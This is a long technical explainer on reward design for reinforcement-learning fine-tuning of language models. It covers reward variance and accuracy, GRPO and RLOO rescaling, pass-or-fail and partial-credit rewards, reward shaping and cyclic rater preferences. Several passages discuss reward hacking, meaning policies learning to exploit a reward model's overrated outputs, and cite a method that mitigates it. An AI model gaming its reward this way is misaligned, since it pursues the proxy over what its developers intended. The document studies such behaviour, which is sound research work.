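The researchers trained the model with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each output's score with the average score of the other outputs sampled for the same prompt. They sampled two outputs per prompt, so each update depended on the gap between two scores. The average squared gap is twice the reward variance.

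The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, using a trained reward model could even raise the true reward faster than using the true reward itself. But this lead didn't last, and with the trained reward models the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall as the language model found outputs that the reward model overrated. With accurate rewards, the language model also had to change less to reach a given true reward.

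Part of the true reward's disadvantage comes from how the researchers put the rewards on a common scale. They divided each reward by the standard deviation of its scores over 5,000 outputs, ten for each of 500 prompts. This makes the total variance 1, and the reward variance is the share that comes from differences between outputs for the same prompt. For the true reward, that share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from some prompts getting higher scores than others whatever Pythia writes, which can't teach it which outputs are better.

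The researchers also measured how well each property of a reward predicted the rise in true reward after one epoch, and repeated the experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B. These are the correlations, where 1 is a perfect positive relationship and 0 is none:

| Experiment | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's outputs | Average of variance and overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
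| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, another model as the true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, another way of scaling rewards | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

The main experiment gives the most favourable result for variance. In the other four, variance alone predicted the true reward only weakly, though it was still a good predictor of the rise in the reward used for training, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.94. Combining variance with accuracy worked much better in three of the four. In the fourth, the reward models all had similar variances, so variance provided little basis for prediction.

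The main experiment compares only a handful of rewards, and one of them is a perfectly accurate reward that the researchers deliberately designed to teach slowly. The negative figure for accuracy is therefore not evidence that accuracy does harm.

### Four public reward models

A second set of experiments used four reward models that other developers had published. The table shows how much each one raised the true reward for three starting models:

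| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three language models, and the score it gave their outputs rose the most in training. For Llama-3.2-1B, that score rose by 0.90, nearly twice as much as with either GRM model. But RM-Gemma-2B was also the least accurate of the four reward models on the language models' outputs, and it never produced the largest rise in true reward. Its high variance made the language models learn quickly, but they also learned its misestimates of the true reward, and more variance would only speed that up.

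A different reward model came first for each starting model, as one would expect from the third theorem. The evidence is mixed, though. For Pythia-1B, the two best results differ by less than the variation between runs. When Razin and colleagues repeated the test with larger versions of the starting models, of about three billion parameters, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B came first for all three, although for one of them the four results were too close to rank reliably. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B also has the highest score of the four on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark. A developer who chose by RewardBench score would therefore have chosen well for the larger models and less well for two of the smaller ones.

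### Ranking outputs and ordering policies

Perfect accuracy guarantees less than it seems to, because accuracy is measured only on individual outputs. A policy produces different outputs with different probabilities, so comparing policies means comparing mixtures of outputs.

In the summary example, suppose one policy always misses the main point and another tosses a coin between the accurate summary and gibberish. The coin-tossing policy scores 0.5 on average under both rewards. The other policy scores 0.2 under the true reward but 0.99 under the compressed reward, so compression reverses the order of the two policies. The compressed reward still has the right best policy, but it fails the stricter representation test that Abel et al. and Skalse and Abate use, because it orders other policies wrongly.

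The compressed reward in the Pythia experiment fails that test in another way. For any one prompt, it is the true reward times a constant, so it ranks every mixture correctly. But the constant is 1 for half of the prompts and 0.001 for the other half. Suppose a change to the model raises the true reward by 0.1 on each prompt where the constant is 1 and lowers it by 0.5 on each of the others. The true reward falls by 0.2 on average, while the compressed reward rises by about 0.05.

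The penalty for drifting from the starting model adds to the distortion. With the researchers' coefficient of 0.05, the best policy multiplies an output's odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, for each point of lead in the score. Dividing the lead by 1,000 reduces this factor to $e^{0.02}$, or 1.02. So on the compressed prompts, even the best policy for the penalised objective is almost the same as the starting model, and more training wouldn't change that. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the first theorem also holds without it and changing the coefficient had no noticeable effect on the trends.

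A reward that orders all policies exactly as the true reward does can differ from it only by one positive factor for all prompts and a separate constant for each prompt. A small factor can slow learning, but it is easy to correct. The remaining cause of slow learning is a true reward that barely separates the outputs the model is likely to write. ArmoRM in the Pythia experiment is an example. It represents the goal perfectly because the researchers used its scores to define the goal, yet the model improved more slowly at first with ArmoRM than with some of its imitations.

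*Learning from Failures* (Sarangi and Sinha, 2026) describes a related gap between ranking and average reward in methods that train directly on successful and failed outputs. A loss that contrasts successes with failures can rank outputs correctly and still give too little probability to the better ones. In the paper's experiments, the best loss for average reward was not the best for ranking search results.

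Developers could detect some compression without any reinforcement learning. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.8 between an accurate summary and one that misses the point implies that raters will choose the accurate one 69% of the time. A gap of 0.01 implies 50.2%. If raters actually choose it 69% of the time, the compressed reward will give a poor estimate of that rate even though its accuracy is perfect. Developers would notice this if they reported loss as well as accuracy on new comparisons, provided the comparisons included outputs the model is likely to write.

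### What rescaling can repair

Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that multiplying all the scores by a constant, the most obvious fix, didn't change the trends. Multiplying the scores enlarges the random error in the estimated gradient as much as the gradient itself. The experiments also used Adam, an optimiser that largely cancels changes in the gradient's overall size. And when only some prompts have compressed scores, multiplying every score by the same constant leaves those prompts' gradients as small as before relative to the rest.

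Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive how large a step such an estimate justifies. If $S$ is the squared size of the true gradient divided by the variance of the estimate from a whole batch, the best step size is a fraction

$$\frac{S}{1+S}$$

of the best step size without noise. When the noise is nine times as strong as the signal, the fraction is one tenth. Multiplying every score by the same constant leaves $S$ unchanged, apart from the effect of the drift penalty. Sampling more outputs or prompts raises $S$, but each one costs computing time.

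Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used policy gradient method, rescales rewards separately for each prompt. It samples a group of outputs for the prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. RLOO also subtracts an average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Suppose a group contains one accurate summary and three that miss the point. The true rewards are 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the compressed rewards are 1, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99. GRPO's rescaling turns both sets into 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, which removes the compression. For the same reason, GRPO would undo the factor of 0.001 in the Pythia experiment, apart from the effect of a small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by 0. The researchers tried GRPO, but only with the four public reward models.

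Dividing by the standard deviation corrects the scale of the scores but not their relative spacing. If one of the three poor summaries is gibberish, the compressed scores become 0.59, 0.57, 0.57 and −1.73, so the update reinforces the two summaries that miss the point almost as much as the good one. The true scores become 1.69, −0.39, −0.39 and −0.91.

Rescaling also enlarges errors. A real reward model's scores vary with irrelevant details such as wording. If that variation is about 0.02 and the real gap is 0.01, the rescaled scores are mostly noise. If every output in a group gets the same score, as happens when all of them fail a test, rescaling can't create a difference between them.

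Dividing by a different number for each prompt also changes the goal. A prompt whose outputs hardly differ in quality now counts as much as one whose outputs differ greatly. Huang and colleagues prove that their gradient estimate is correct on average only for methods that subtract a baseline from the reward without also dividing it, which excludes GRPO.

A developer can also change the prompts instead of the reward. In *MMR1*, Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025) train models to reason about images and text, favoring prompts on which the current model's answers vary in correctness and reasoning. They draw the remaining prompts at random so that training still covers the whole range, and they update the selection as the model improves. In their experiments, this made training more stable and improved results on mathematics and logic problems. The drawback is that measuring the variation requires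 the model to regularly answer every prompt several times.

Leng and colleagues support the method with a theorem that the expected gain from each step is at least a constant times the reward variance. The theorem is the converse of what Razin and colleagues prove, and it assumes that the squared gradient is always at least some fixed fraction of the variance. For a tabular policy, that fraction can be as small as the probability of a rare output, so the guaranteed gain may be tiny.

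Another possible fix is to train the reward model to leave a wider margin between preferred and rejected outputs. Razin and colleagues suggest this but consider the best way to raise the variance an open question. Averaging several reward models may also help, since they are less likely to all be flat on the same prompts.

### Errors that speed up learning

High variance at the start doesn't guarantee that learning will stay fast. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows how training on the true reward can get stuck at mediocre outputs.

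In one of their simulations, the best output gets a reward of 1, a mediocre one gets 0.8 and all others get −1. If the model starts by writing the mediocre output 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time, the mediocre output's probability grows much faster, because the gradient for each output is proportional to its probability. The best output falls further behind, and soon the model writes the mediocre one almost every time. By then the reward variance has fallen from about 0.29 to nearly 0, and further progress is extremely slow.

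Changing the mediocre output's reward to −1 introduces a serious error about the goal and lowers the starting variance to 0.004. But training no longer shifts probability toward the mediocre output, so probability moves directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough at the start. Someone who chose between these two rewards by their starting variance could therefore choose the slower one.

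The proof assumes that the model learns nothing about other outputs when training raises the probability of one. If the mediocre and best outputs share features, learning the first may help the model learn the second, and the trap may not form. If their features conflict, the delay is even longer, and the model may never reach the best output.

Other errors matter less. A wrong score has little effect if the language model almost never writes the output, or if the score is below the model's current average and the output isn't actually the best one. Shang and colleagues adjust accuracy to reflect this. Their version does not count it as an error when a reward model ranks a worse output above a better one, as long as the worse output still scores below the language model's average.

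They tested it by training four language models with 13 reward models each. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the rise in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, predicted the rise much less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts. Nobody yet has a test that takes little compute and reliably identifies which reward model will teach a given language model best.

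Raising the reward's variance to speed up training may also move the model sooner into regions where the reward model's scores are wrong. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) links flat regions of the training objective to higher reward model accuracy, and penalises large gradients to steer training towards them. In its experiments, this prevented more exploitation of the reward model's errors than the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. This is compatible with the finding about variance, because a reward that is flat at the starting model prevents learning, while a flat region later in training can be a safer place to stop.

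### Best-of-N needs only the ranking

A developer can avoid the gradient by using best-of-N sampling. The language model writes $N$ outputs for a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The gaps between the scores don't affect which output is chosen.

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for picking the best of a set of candidates, because it ranks them as the true reward does. In the summary example, four attempts include at least one accurate summary 59% of the time, and 16 attempts do so 97% of the time. The compressed reward picks an accurate summary whenever there is one, as the true reward would.

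The language model doesn't improve, so the developer has to pay to generate $N$ outputs for every question. The method will also rarely find an output that the model hardly ever writes. If the accurate summary had a probability of one in a million, 16 attempts would almost always miss it, however good the reward model was.

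## Pass-or-fail rewards for language models

For some tasks, developers don't need a reward model because a program can check the answer. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which each problem has a reference answer and an output gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

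If the checker makes no mistakes, a pass-or-fail reward represents the goal of correctness exactly. A language model's average reward on a problem is its chance of answering correctly, so the reward ranks all policies by their success rates. The goal covers only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful derivation. How well the reward teaches depends heavily on how often the model already succeeds.

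### Groups with both right and wrong answers

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the reward variance is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.001 when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Low variance makes the gradient small, even though the reward is accurate.

GRPO and RLOO learn only from differences within a group of sampled outputs, so a group of $G$ outputs that are all right or all wrong doesn't affect the update. The chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

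$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

For groups of 16, this gives:

| Success rate | Reward variance | Groups with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 14.9% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 81.5% |
| 50% | 0.25 | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 81.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 1.6% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the model has to write about 1,000 answers for each group it can learn from. Such groups are just as rare at 99.9%, but the model then has little left to learn. *DRIFT* (2026) counts a problem as medium difficulty if at least 80% of its groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. With groups of 16, that covers success rates from about 10% to 90%.

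When a group contains both correct and wrong answers, GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that each correct answer's weight is the square root of the ratio of wrong answers to correct ones. A single correct answer among 16 gets a weight of 3.9, even if it was a lucky guess, and each wrong answer gets −0.26.

*Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, when a group contains both passes and failures, GRPO's average update points in the same direction as the exact gradient and differs only in length. With groups of 16, and counting groups that all pass or all fail as zero, the average update is about 3.9 times the exact gradient at a success rate of 0.1% and about 1.9 times at 50%. For a tabular policy, the exact gradient is 250 times smaller at 0.1% than at 50%, and GRPO's larger multiplier at 0.1% offsets only a factor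 of two of that difference.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) recommends scoring answers +1 or −1 without subtracting the group's average. When all 16 answers in a group fail, training then makes each of them less likely, and the paper proves that on average this raises the chance that at least one answer in a group succeeds. But the exact gradient has the same direction as with rewards of 1 and 0 and is only twice as large. Nearly everything else the model could write is also wrong, so a single group of failures provides very little information about which answers would succeed.

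*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems on which every sampled answer was wrong, across checkpoints from two versions of GRPO. This share had a correlation of −0.86 with performance. The correlation can't show how much these failures slowed learning, because a weaker model also fails on more problems.

### Partial credit for a film quote

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, varied both the reward and the starting success rate. In their simplest task, a model had to produce the exact line from a film that compares life to a box of chocolates. They used models from Qwen, a family of open language models, and prepared three versions of each: one unmodified, one primed by fine-tuning on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were the target line, and one trained to suppress the line.

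The sparse reward was 1 for an output containing the line, with a deduction of up to 0.5 for extra text, and 0 for anything else. The dense reward gave partial credit for similarity:

$$r_{\text{dense}}=1-\frac{D}{n},$$

where $D$ is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the output into the target and $n$ is the length of the longer of the two. The table shows how often each model produced the line, mostly measured over 10,000 samples.

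| Model | Unmodified, before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward | Primed, before training | After sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% | 28.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 92.5% |

The suppressed models stayed at 0% with either reward. The unmodified Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then learned the line quickly. For Qwen3-1.7B, partial credit made a large difference because an output with half the line correct scored higher than one with none of it correct.

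However, the primed Qwen3-1.7B produced the exact line less often after training with the dense reward, which gives partial credit, than with the sparse one. Clay and colleagues suggest that edit distance gives too little incentive to be exact. For example, the target spells "youre" without an apostrophe. An output that differs only by adding the apostrophe scores about 0.99 under the dense reward and 0 under the sparse one, while an exact match scores 1 under both. Once a model writes only these two versions, the difference in the dense reward is too small to teach it much.

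### Partial credit for a maths problem

The other task was a competition problem, which asks how many pairs of integers $(x,y)$ between −100 and 100 satisfy

$$12x^2-xy-6y^2=0.$$

The left side factors into $(4x-3y)(3x+2y)$. The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67, which makes 118. Both counts include $(0,0)$, so the correct answer is 117.

For the dense reward, a second language model checked each solution for five milestones, from setting up the factorisation to subtracting the duplicate pair. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, with later steps earning more so that the model wouldn't learn to stop at the early ones. An answer of 117 scored 1 and an answer of 118 scored 0.6, regardless of which milestones the solution reached. A solution lost 0.3 if it repeated itself without reaching the right answer, and 0.5 if it left out the required answer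 format.

Clay and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this problem and checked 128 answers from each:

| | Primed | Unmodified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| After sparse reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| After dense reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

When the suppressed model was trained with the dense reward, its average reward rose to about 0.6 while its share of correct answers stayed at 0%. Clay and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was relearning the intermediate steps. But a model gets 0.6 either for answering 118 or for reaching all five milestones and then giving some other wrong answer, and the average doesn't show which of these it learned. Once every output scores about 0.6, the reward variance is close to 0 again, and the higher reward for 117 has no effect on a model that never writes it.

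The dense reward also ranks policies differently than the goal does. A model that always answers 118 is never right but averages 0.6, while a model that answers 117 half the time and otherwise earns nothing averages 0.5. Always answering 117 is still the best policy, so the different ranking matters most for a model that can't reach that policy.

Clay and colleagues present their results as evidence against the view, which they attribute to Yue and colleagues among others, that reinforcement learning only makes a language model more likely to give answers it could already find with enough attempts. Partial credit raised success far beyond what the sparse reward achieved, from 10.2% to 92.2% in the maths task. But the models it helped could already succeed occasionally, and models that began at 0% failed with both rewards. These experiments therefore show that partial credit can make a rare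 success common, but not that it can produce success where there was none. Partial credit also required designers who knew the solution well enough to write milestones for this one problem.

The starting success rate doesn't fully explain the results either. Qwen2-7B began at 3.5% on the film quote and reached 99.9% with the sparse reward, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began at 3.9% on the maths problem and stalled near 10%. At those starting rates, more than 40% of groups of 16 would contain both successes and failures. Many different derivations lead to the maths problem's answer, 117, which may make its successes harder to learn from than repetitions of one fixed sentence.

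A rising score is weak evidence that a reward is teaching its goal. In another experiment, Clay and colleagues trained models with random rewards, which on average favour no output. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved at maths when its 100 training prompts were all maths problems. Their explanation is that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts reinforce whatever the model already tends to write, which helps if that is usually correct. This fits OLMo 3, another open model, less well. It was already usually correct on a test of school maths, scoring 86%, but fell to about 32% after the same kind of training.

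### What shaping can change

Unlike partial credit, potential-based shaping doesn't change the goal. For a language model, the state $s_t$ is the prompt $x$ and the first $t$ words of the output, so the potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each unfinished answer. With no discount and a final potential of 0, the shaping rewards for any output, right or wrong, add up to the same constant, $-\Phi(x)$. The differences between outputs' total rewards stay the same, so the variance is still $p(1-p)$ and the exact gradient doesn't change. An algorithm that gives each output a single score, as standard GRPO does, removes the constant when it subtracts the group's average, so 16 wrong answers still get equal scores.

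Shaping can only help an algorithm that gives credit to individual steps. Suppose a model tries algebra 25% of the time and otherwise guesses. Algebra works 80% of the time and guessing never does, so the success rate is 20%. A developer who knows these chances sets the potential to 0.2 at the prompt, 0.8 once the model has chosen algebra and 0 once it has decided to guess. The shaped rewards are then:

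| Attempt | Choosing the method | Carrying it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, correct | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Algebra, with a slip | +0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Guessing | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Both kinds of failure have the same total reward, but an algorithm that credits each step with its own reward can now learn from a failed attempt that algebra was a good choice, even in a group with no correct answers. That information comes from the potential, so the developer must already have it.

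If the potentials are the model's true chances of success, this way of giving credit leaves the average update unchanged and usually makes individual updates less noisy, but inaccurate potentials can push the model in the wrong direction. It is safer to credit each step with the sum of all the rewards that follow it, which equals the answer's plain reward minus $\Phi(s_t)$. Since $\Phi(s_t)$ depends only on text the model has already written, subtracting it can't change the average update, though a poor potential can make individual updates noisier.

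Partial credit gives different totals to different wrong answers, so it can create a signal where the sparse reward has none. For the same reason, it can change how policies rank. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* makes this point about one-time bonuses for milestones, which can change how attempts rank even though an agent can't collect them repeatedly.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

Several recent methods turn one reward for a finished output into many smaller ones. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a reward model's score for an output among its words or phrases, using the Shapley value from game theory. A phrase's share is the change in score when it is added, averaged over every order in which the phrases could be added. Suppose a reward model for film reviews scores "bad" at −1, "not" at 0 and "not bad" at 0.5. Adding "not" first changes the score by 0, and adding it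 after "bad" changes the score by 1.5, so its share is 0.75. The share for "bad" is −0.25, and the two shares add up to the full score of 0.5.

The shares always add up to the original score, so with no discount, every output keeps its total reward and every policy keeps its value. Since the objective is the same, any gain must come from how the model learns. Cao and colleagues train with PPO, a policy gradient method that credits each word with the rewards that come after it. But a phrase's share can depend on words written later, and PPO leaves out a later word's effect on that earlier reward. Its average update can therefore differ from the gradient of the original objective.

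Cao and colleagues warn that the method may not suit checkers that look only at the final answer. With such a checker, adding a correct final answer changes the score from 0 to 1 whatever else is present, so the answer gets all the credit, leaving none for the reasoning, and the reward is as sparse as before. When the answer is wrong, every share is 0.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, replace actions instead of deleting them. They ask how the outcome would have changed if the agent had acted differently at some steps but had the same luck wherever possible. An action that made no difference gets no credit, even if a lucky reward followed it. They prove that redistributing the rewards this way leaves the best policy unchanged. They have tested the method in small tabular environments but not on language models.

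Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, use the chance of success as a potential and estimate it with the language model itself. They cut a solution into segments where the model is most uncertain about its next word. At each cut, they make the model answer immediately several times and record how often it is right. A segment's score is the final reward plus

$$\alpha\big(\gamma_k\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big),$$

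where $\alpha$ is 0.3 and $\gamma_k$ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. On a problem where every one of these quick answers is wrong, all the potentials are 0 and the method adds nothing.

Ai and colleagues deliberately give up the shaping guarantee by varying the discount to favour short solutions. They prove that any correct solution still has a higher total than any incorrect one if $\alpha$ is below 0.5. This doesn't rank policies by success rate, however, because a slightly less accurate model can get a higher average reward by being brief. When they lowered the minimum discount to 0.7, the model cut its reasoning short and became less accurate. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, suggest using predicted remaining length as a potential, which would keep the guarantee, but they leave training with it to future work. Such a potential couldn't make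 short answers more valuable than they are under the original reward.

Ai and colleagues also criticise an earlier method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning, for rewarding each segment by the gap between the final result and the current potential. A model that reaches a position with low potential and then recovers gets a larger bonus, much like the bicycle that earned rewards by circling. Late in training with that method, they saw spikes in how often the potential fell from one segment to the next, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

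*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) learns a bonus from 64 auxiliary tasks and adds it to a reward model's score. A training penalty pushes the bonus towards a sum of differences in potential, and Chu concludes that an exact match leaves the best policy unchanged. But the method doesn't fix the final potential at 0. Without discounting, the bonus is then $\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $s_T$ is the finished output, so the bonus can be any function of that output. Chu also trains the bonus to help separate preferred outputs from rejected ones, which a constant for each prompt couldn't do. An improved reward model explains the measured gains better than faster learning of the same goal does.

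In *Residual Advantage*, Chen and Pang (2026) use a stronger language model as a teacher. Each word's credit is the checker's verdict on the whole answer plus an adjustment, which is positive where the teacher favours the chosen word more than its alternatives. The adjustments average zero within an answer, so the average credit still equals the checker's verdict. They acknowledge that the adjustments can still change the gradient, because changing the probabilities of different words requires different changes to the model's parameters. The teacher therefore provides a signal even when every answer in a group is wrong, and part of that signal rewards imitating the teacher.

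| Method | Effect on the goal | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Preserved if there is no discount | Average reward rose from 6.86 to 9.27 for film reviews, 1.60 to 4.35 for summaries and 6.93 to 7.31 for instructions, compared with a single reward at the end |
| Li and colleagues | Best policy preserved | Faster learning in small environments, including some where earlier methods failed |
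| Ai and colleagues | Adds a preference for short solutions | 2.6 to 3.8 points more accurate than GRPO over five maths benchmarks, with 23% to 32% fewer tokens |
| Chu | Can change | From 84.3% to 90.8% on an instruction benchmark and from 44.5% to 53.4% on a maths benchmark, compared with GRPO |
| Chen and Pang | Adds an incentive to imitate a teacher | 1.7 to 3.6 points more accurate on average over three maths benchmarks |

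The gains aren't comparable across rows, because the models, tasks and measures differ. The first row reports the same kind of score that the models trained on, so its gain could come partly from exploiting the reward model's errors. Cao and colleagues also had other language models compare the outputs. Those models chose the summaries from Cao and colleagues' method 61% of the time and its answers to instructions 56% of the time.

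### Changing the problems or the starting model

Developers can also keep the reward unchanged and choose problems of medium difficulty. Leng and colleagues do this partly by giving each problem a score of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's current pass rate. This score is 0 if every sampled answer is wrong, but a separate score for varied reasoning can still give some priority to a problem the model has never solved.

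This avoids wasting samples, but it doesn't make any single hard problem easier to learn. It helps with hard problems only if practice on easier ones raises the model's success rate there too. It also gives problems of medium difficulty more weight in the average that training maximises. This weighting wouldn't affect a model that could solve everything, but one with limited capacity may do better on those problems and worse on others.

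Larger groups help with a single hard problem, but they may have to be very large. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group needs about 700 answers to have an even chance of including a correct one.

Changing the starting model can take far fewer resources. Priming raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate on the film quote from 0.48% to 14%. Training with the same sparse reward then raised it to 98.7%, compared with 10% without priming. But priming needs correct outputs to train on, and developers have no proof of an open problem to use, even though a checker could verify one.

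## Raters whose preferences form a cycle

Suppose a user asks a language model for a dinner recipe, and the model can write a quick one, a cheap one or a healthy one. A third of the raters rank them quick, cheap, healthy. Another third rank them cheap, healthy, quick, and the rest rank them healthy, quick, cheap. Each rater is consistent. But two thirds prefer quick to cheap, two thirds prefer cheap to healthy, and two thirds prefer healthy to quick.

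This pattern is a Condorcet cycle, a term from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. The group's preferences violate transitivity, although no single rater's do. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart use the same percentages to show how a cycle affects a reward model.

### The best scalar fit

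Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds chance of being preferred corresponds to a lead of $\log 2$, or about 0.69 points. The scores of the three recipes would have to satisfy

$$r_{\text{quick}}-r_{\text{cheap}}=r_{\text{cheap}}-r_{\text{healthy}}=r_{\text{healthy}}-r_{\text{quick}}=\log 2.$$

No scalar reward fits the data, because the three differences would have to add up to $3\log 2$, or about 2.08, but they add up to 0 whatever the scores are.

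Training still produces a reward model, because the loss has a minimum. The loss is strictly convex in the score gaps, so only one set of gaps minimizes it. The data stay the same if the quick, cheap and healthy recipes each move one place around the loop, so the gaps in that set must be equal. The gaps around the loop also add up to 0, so each gap is 0 and all three recipes get the same score.

This reward model predicts a 50% chance for every comparison, and its average loss is 0.693. Predicting the true percentages would give a loss of 0.637. A reward that ranked the recipes in the order quick, cheap, healthy, with one point between each, would match two of the three majorities, but its loss would be 0.918 because its prediction for the third would be far off.

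If the language model writes only these three recipes, the reward variance is 0 and policy gradient training changes nothing. The training curve would be flat, as it is with a compressed reward, so a developer might conclude that the reward is right but teaches badly. The usual repairs don't work here. Multiplying equal scores by 1,000 leaves them equal. GRPO's rescaling does harm, because the fitted scores won't be exactly equal in practice. With 1,000 comparisons of each pair, sampling error alone typically leaves gaps of about 0.05, which GRPO makes as large as it would make real differences. The model then learns to favour whichever recipe happened to score highest.

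Leaving the model unchanged also favors some recipes over others. Suppose it starts by writing the quick recipe 80% of the time and the other two 10% each. A model that always writes the healthy recipe would win 62% of comparisons against it, but training on the reward wouldn't move the original model away from its starting mix.

### When the majorities agree but the percentages don't

A weaker requirement is that a reward give the higher score to whichever of two outputs the majority prefers. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if there are no ties, such a reward exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every set of three outputs is enough to rule out cycles.

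The Bradley-Terry model must also match the percentages, which is harder. Each percentage can be written as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of winning and the chance of losing. Xing proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that matching scores exist exactly when the log-odds add up to 0 around every loop. Preferences can fail this test without forming a Condorcet cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) likewise notes that preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive.

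In one of Xing's examples, output A beats both B and C by a little, and B beats C by a lot. For instance, A might win 60% of comparisons against each of the others, and B might win 88% against C. The majorities then rank the outputs A, B, C. But the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.4, 2.0 and −0.4, which add up to 2.0, while a Bradley-Terry model requires them to add up to 0. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives B a score of 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0, so it ranks B first even though most raters prefer A to B.

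The fit does this because it matches total wins. If raters compare every pair equally often, then at the minimum of the loss, each output's predicted total wins equal its observed total. An output's predicted wins rise with its score, so the output with the most wins gets the highest score. B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so B scores higher. Ranking options by their average share of wins is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Dong and colleagues credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) with showing that Bradley-Terry training reproduces the Borda ranking.

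The order of A and B therefore depends on C. If the developers leave C out of the comparisons, A comes first.

### What pooling hides

Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. In the recipe example, the hidden context is the rater's group. A reward model given the rater's group could represent each group's ranking exactly, so the cycle exists only in the pooled data.

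Pooling can also produce a misleading reward without any cycle. Suppose a technical answer is worth 3 points more than a plain one to 60% of users, and 10 points less to the other 40%, who may misunderstand it and get hurt. On average, the technical answer is worth 2.2 points less. But if each group's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the technical answer wins 57% of the pooled comparisons, so a reward model scores it 0.29 points higher. This scalar reward fits the pooled data perfectly, but pooling mostly discards how much the choice mattered to each group.

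Developers could train a separate reward for each group. They would need to know who the raters are, collect enough comparisons from each group, and decide which reward to use for a user whose group they don't know. They also make that last decision, usually without noticing, when they train a single reward for everyone.

### Lost information and disagreement

Most reward models first turn an output into a list of numbers, called its representation, and then calculate a score from that list. If two outputs have the same representation, they must get the same score. Dong and colleagues use this to split a reward model's excess loss, which is the amount by which its loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true percentages:

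$$\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{lost information}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

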